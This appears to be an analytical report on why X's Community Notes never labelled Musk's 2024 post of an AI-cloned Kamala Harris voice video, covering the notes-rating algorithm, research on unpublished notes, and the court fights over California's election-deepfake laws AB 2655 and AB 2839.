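Whether a note appeared doesn't show whether Musk broke the manipulated media rule, because a note is not a ruling on whether a post breaks X's rules. When Twitter launched the programme in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, it said the notes were for misleading posts outside "circumstances where something breaks our rules". That history comes from *Rated Not Helpful*, an October 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online disinformation.

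### Silence from X

X did not answer the press, and The Decoder noted that the company had not responded to the video. No reply to Public Citizen's letter is known. As a result, nobody outside X knows whether its staff accepted the post as satire, thought it broke the rule but chose not to act, or never looked at it.

The volume of material on X can't explain why the company did nothing about Musk's post, which passed 100 million views in two days and appeared in the national news. Staff had still been labelling posts under the rule in late 2023. X does have too much material to review everything. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in the California litigation, puts the total at roughly 170 billion posts a year. X also received about 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, or some 1.2 million a day.

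After buying the company, Musk dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, an outside advisory group, and reportedly dismissed most of the employees who moderated content. Those who remained would have had to label a post by the company's owner. There is no evidence that Musk told anyone to leave it alone, but they may have done so without being told.

### How a proposed note gets shown

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation that analysed X's public data on notes, describe much the same process:

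1. A user signs up as a contributor. X requires a phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations.
2. The new contributor rates other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X allows them to write notes only after enough of their ratings have matched the final outcome.
3. A contributor proposes a note on a post. It starts with the status "Needs more ratings", and only other contributors can see it.
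4. Once the note has five ratings, an algorithm assesses it. The algorithm gives more weight to contributors with a good record and looks for approval from people who have disagreed about earlier notes.
5. X shows the note to everyone only if its status changes to "Helpful".

A majority of raters is therefore not enough to make a note appear. Suppose 300 contributors who usually side with Democrats call a note helpful, and 100 who usually side with Republicans call it unhelpful. Three-quarters of the raters approve, but the note is likely to stay hidden because all the approval comes from one side. X does not make clear how much agreement it requires, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas.

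This design stops one political camp from putting warnings on the other's posts whenever it likes. Some researchers have found that contributors do tend to target their opponents, according to Chopra (2025) in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*. But the design also means that notes rarely reach the posts people argue about most. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, calls this a "paradox of consensus" because the agreement that makes people trust the notes may also keep notes off controversial material.

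Musk's post was a difficult case even by these standards, because it came from a Trump supporter and mocked Trump's likely opponent. Contributors also had to decide whether readers needed a note. Someone who knew the voice was fake, and thought everyone else did too, could reject an accurate note as unnecessary.

### The notes that users proposed

Birdwatch Archive (2024), a website that preserves notes and their ratings, has several proposed notes for Musk's post. The earliest one found dates from 07:10 UTC on 27 July, about eight hours after he posted. Its author wanted a standard warning that the video was digitally altered and said contributors had a duty to flag deepfakes quickly. The note's only source was a link to the Community Notes guide, which is not evidence about the video.

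Less than 40 minutes later, a second contributor proposed a better note, which is also in Birdwatch Archive. It described the video as satirical, "as mentioned by the original poster", said that the video used AI to replicate Harris, and linked to Kohls's own post. Kohls agreed with both statements, and the note did not accuse Musk of anything, so it was about as acceptable to Musk's supporters as a correction could be.

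Other contributors thought no correction was needed. One argued on 28 July that the link to Mr Reagan's account was enough. Contributors also disagreed about whether a note was needed on a later Musk post, a joking reply with Kohls's captioned original embedded in it. In a 29 July entry in Birdwatch Archive that begins "NNN", for "no note needed", a contributor wrote that the reply was clearly satirical and that the word "parody" was visible in the embedded post. The contributor told anyone who still wanted a note to propose it on Kohls's post. That was a good argument about the reply, but it did not apply to Musk's post of 26 July, where the word was missing.

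Another proposal, apparently for the same reply, said the video used AI to imitate Harris's voice without disclosing it, and cited a federal election agency on the threat to voters. Birdwatch Archive records one contributor's vote of "not helpful" on 31 July.

No note was visible on Sunday morning, 28 July, according to Rolling Stone's *Elon Musk Shares Kamala Harris Deepfake* (2024), and none was visible on 29 July either. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited Musk's post as an example of one with an accurate proposed note that X was still not displaying. There is no record of a note appearing after that. At least one contributor was still rating the second proposed note on 5 November, election day.

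A shortage of ratings probably wasn't the reason, since the Center studied only posts whose proposed notes had at least 150 ratings between them. The status "Needs more ratings" is slightly misleading because, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains, it also covers notes that many people have rated without agreeing.

### How unusual was the missing note?

It was normal for a proposed note to go unpublished. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes submitted between January 2021 and March 2025 never reached the public. For notes in English, the share that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. These figures make the system look worse than it is, because many proposals don't deserve publication. The most active English-language contributor appears to be an automated account that submitted over 43,000 notes about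 cryptocurrency scams, of which X published 3.1%.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election, looking only for proposed notes that agreed with independent fact-checks. On 209 of the posts, or 74%, it found an accurate note that X was not showing. The Center presents this as 74% of accurate notes, but it is 74% of all the posts, including some with no accurate note. X was showing notes on only 20 of the 283. If all 20 were accurate, 229 posts had an accurate note and X did not show it on 209 of them, or 91%, so the Center's figure understates the problem. The Center wants stricter regulation of platforms and judged the notes' accuracy itself, but its criteria were reasonable.

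Renée DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found a still clearer failure. After the Los Angeles primary in June 2026, users claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a one-minute delay in a results feed, and official records disproved it. DiResta counted 60 proposed notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour, and X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no consensus, so she concluded that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

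The Los Angeles raters could not agree on a fact that anyone could look up. Nobody disputed the basic facts about the Harris video, since its creator had confirmed them, and that should have made a note easier to approve. But DiResta's case shows that accuracy isn't enough for approval when one side would rather not see a correction.

Ayers, the plaintiffs' expert in California, makes the case for the system. One of his own studies found that 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. He also cites a survey experiment in which 1,810 Americans trusted notes more than simple warning flags. The large analysis that found notes roughly halve reposts also found that users were 80% more likely to delete a post once it had a note. These findings are good evidence that notes work when people can see them, but they don't apply to a post whose notes stay hidden.

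Ayers also checked a database of political deepfakes and found "counterspeech" on 406 of 656 separate posts, or 62%. He counted a post if a user had replied that the material was fake, or if X's AI assistant Grok would identify it as fake when asked. By that standard, a single sceptical reply to Musk's post would have been enough for it to count.

The evidence also doesn't suggest that X exempts Musk from notes. Ayers says that Musk has received notes many times and cites one from November 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found none on 50 of his posts that fact-checkers had linked to false or misleading election claims. But X fails to show notes on most misleading election posts by anyone, so political disagreement among raters explains the result without any interference.

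Even a successful note might have come too late. Notes took an average of 14 days to appear in early 2025, whereas Musk's post had received most of its views by the second day. One of the faster notes in the Center's sample, on a false claim about Biden's health, appeared after nearly 16 hours. The note received 661,100 views, while the post making the claim received 23.3 million.

### A rule for everyone but the owner?

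X's critics focused more on the company's staff than on Community Notes. Nora Benavidez, a lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press, was among those who argued that a rule has no force if the platform's owner can ignore it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) made a similar argument about the whole industry. Federal rules on disclosing AI in political advertisements were still unfinished, so the government was relying on platforms to regulate themselves, and the owner of one had apparently violated his own platform's policy.

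This argument assumes that Musk broke the rule, which is doubtful because there is so little evidence that the post confused people about a public issue. X was also free to leave a post unlabelled even if it broke the rule. Critics have a stronger complaint about X's silence. If X had said the post was satire, people could have compared its reasoning with the rule's text and with its decisions about other users. Without any explanation, they could not tell whether the decision was defensible or a favour to the owner. Researchers could test for favouritism directly by checking how X treated less famous users who shared the same video without a label.

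Musk, who posted the video, could dismiss a moderator who labeled it, rewrite the rule or abolish it, and no outside body could overrule him. This makes self-governance at X weaker than at most companies, where a moderator who labels a politician's post is acting against an outsider.

### California tries to take over the decision

On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, keeping a promise he had made after seeing the video. He posted that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal". Kohls sued within minutes, and X Corp. sued in November.

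AB 2655 applied to large platforms and covered digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Platforms had to answer a user's report within 36 hours and remove or label qualifying material within 72. They had to remove fake portrayals likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, mainly in the 120 days before an election. AB 2839 targeted people who post or repost such material. It allowed others to sue them and required labels on satire and parody (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

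AB 2655 was not due to take effect until January 2025, so it never applied to Musk's post. If it had, the post would have fallen within the law's 120-day period, but the result would still have been uncertain because the law exempted satire and parody without defining either. Reviewers would have faced much the same problem as they did under X's own rule. At a hearing on AB 2839, which defines deceptive material almost identically, California's lawyers would say only that people could argue either way about the Harris video, according to X Corp.

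In its complaint, X Corp. argued that AB 2655 replaced the judgments of platforms with "the judgments of the State". It also objected that officials and candidates could sue a platform for leaving too much online but nobody could sue it for removing too much, so a cautious company would take down anything doubtful, including jokes. On appeal, X Corp. added that Congress had passed Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, partly to encourage platforms to regulate themselves.

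Judge Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons:

| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Large platforms | People who distribute deepfakes |
| Date of ruling | 5 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| Ground | Conflict with Section 230 | Violation of the First Amendment |

On AB 2655, he held that removing and labelling users' posts is a publisher's work, and that Section 230 bars states from imposing liability for that work. He did not decide whether the law also violated freedom of speech. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) reported that both laws were struck down on constitutional grounds, but this is true of AB 2655 only in the loose sense that the Constitution makes federal law override state law.

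Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated based on content, viewpoint and speaker. He also considered the law too vague and said its compulsory disclaimers would "kill the joke". In his view, California should have relied on fact-checking and counterspeech instead of moving straight to censorship. Journalists and fact-checkers quickly explained that the Harris video was fake, but nothing from X's own counterspeech tool appeared on the post itself, where most viewers would have needed it.

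California appealed in September 2025. In its opening brief in January 2026, the state asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to revive AB 2655. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported the opposing arguments from X, Rumble (a video platform) and others. The court had not ruled when X filed its answer on 11 March. The briefs concern AB 2655, not the First Amendment ruling on AB 2839.

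X's case against California is strong, partly because of how the laws originated. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had promised to outlaw a particular video that mocked his party's candidate, which is a good reason not to let state officials decide what counts as parody. But X can have the right to make that decision and still make it badly, and Section 230 protects it whether its staff review a post carefully or ignore it. Musk had also taken a side in the election, so he was no more neutral than Newsom.

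X has since shown that it can require labels on AI material when it chooses. In March 2026 it introduced a penalty for users who post AI-generated war videos without labelling them. The rule does not cover election campaigns, so it would not have required a label on the Harris video.
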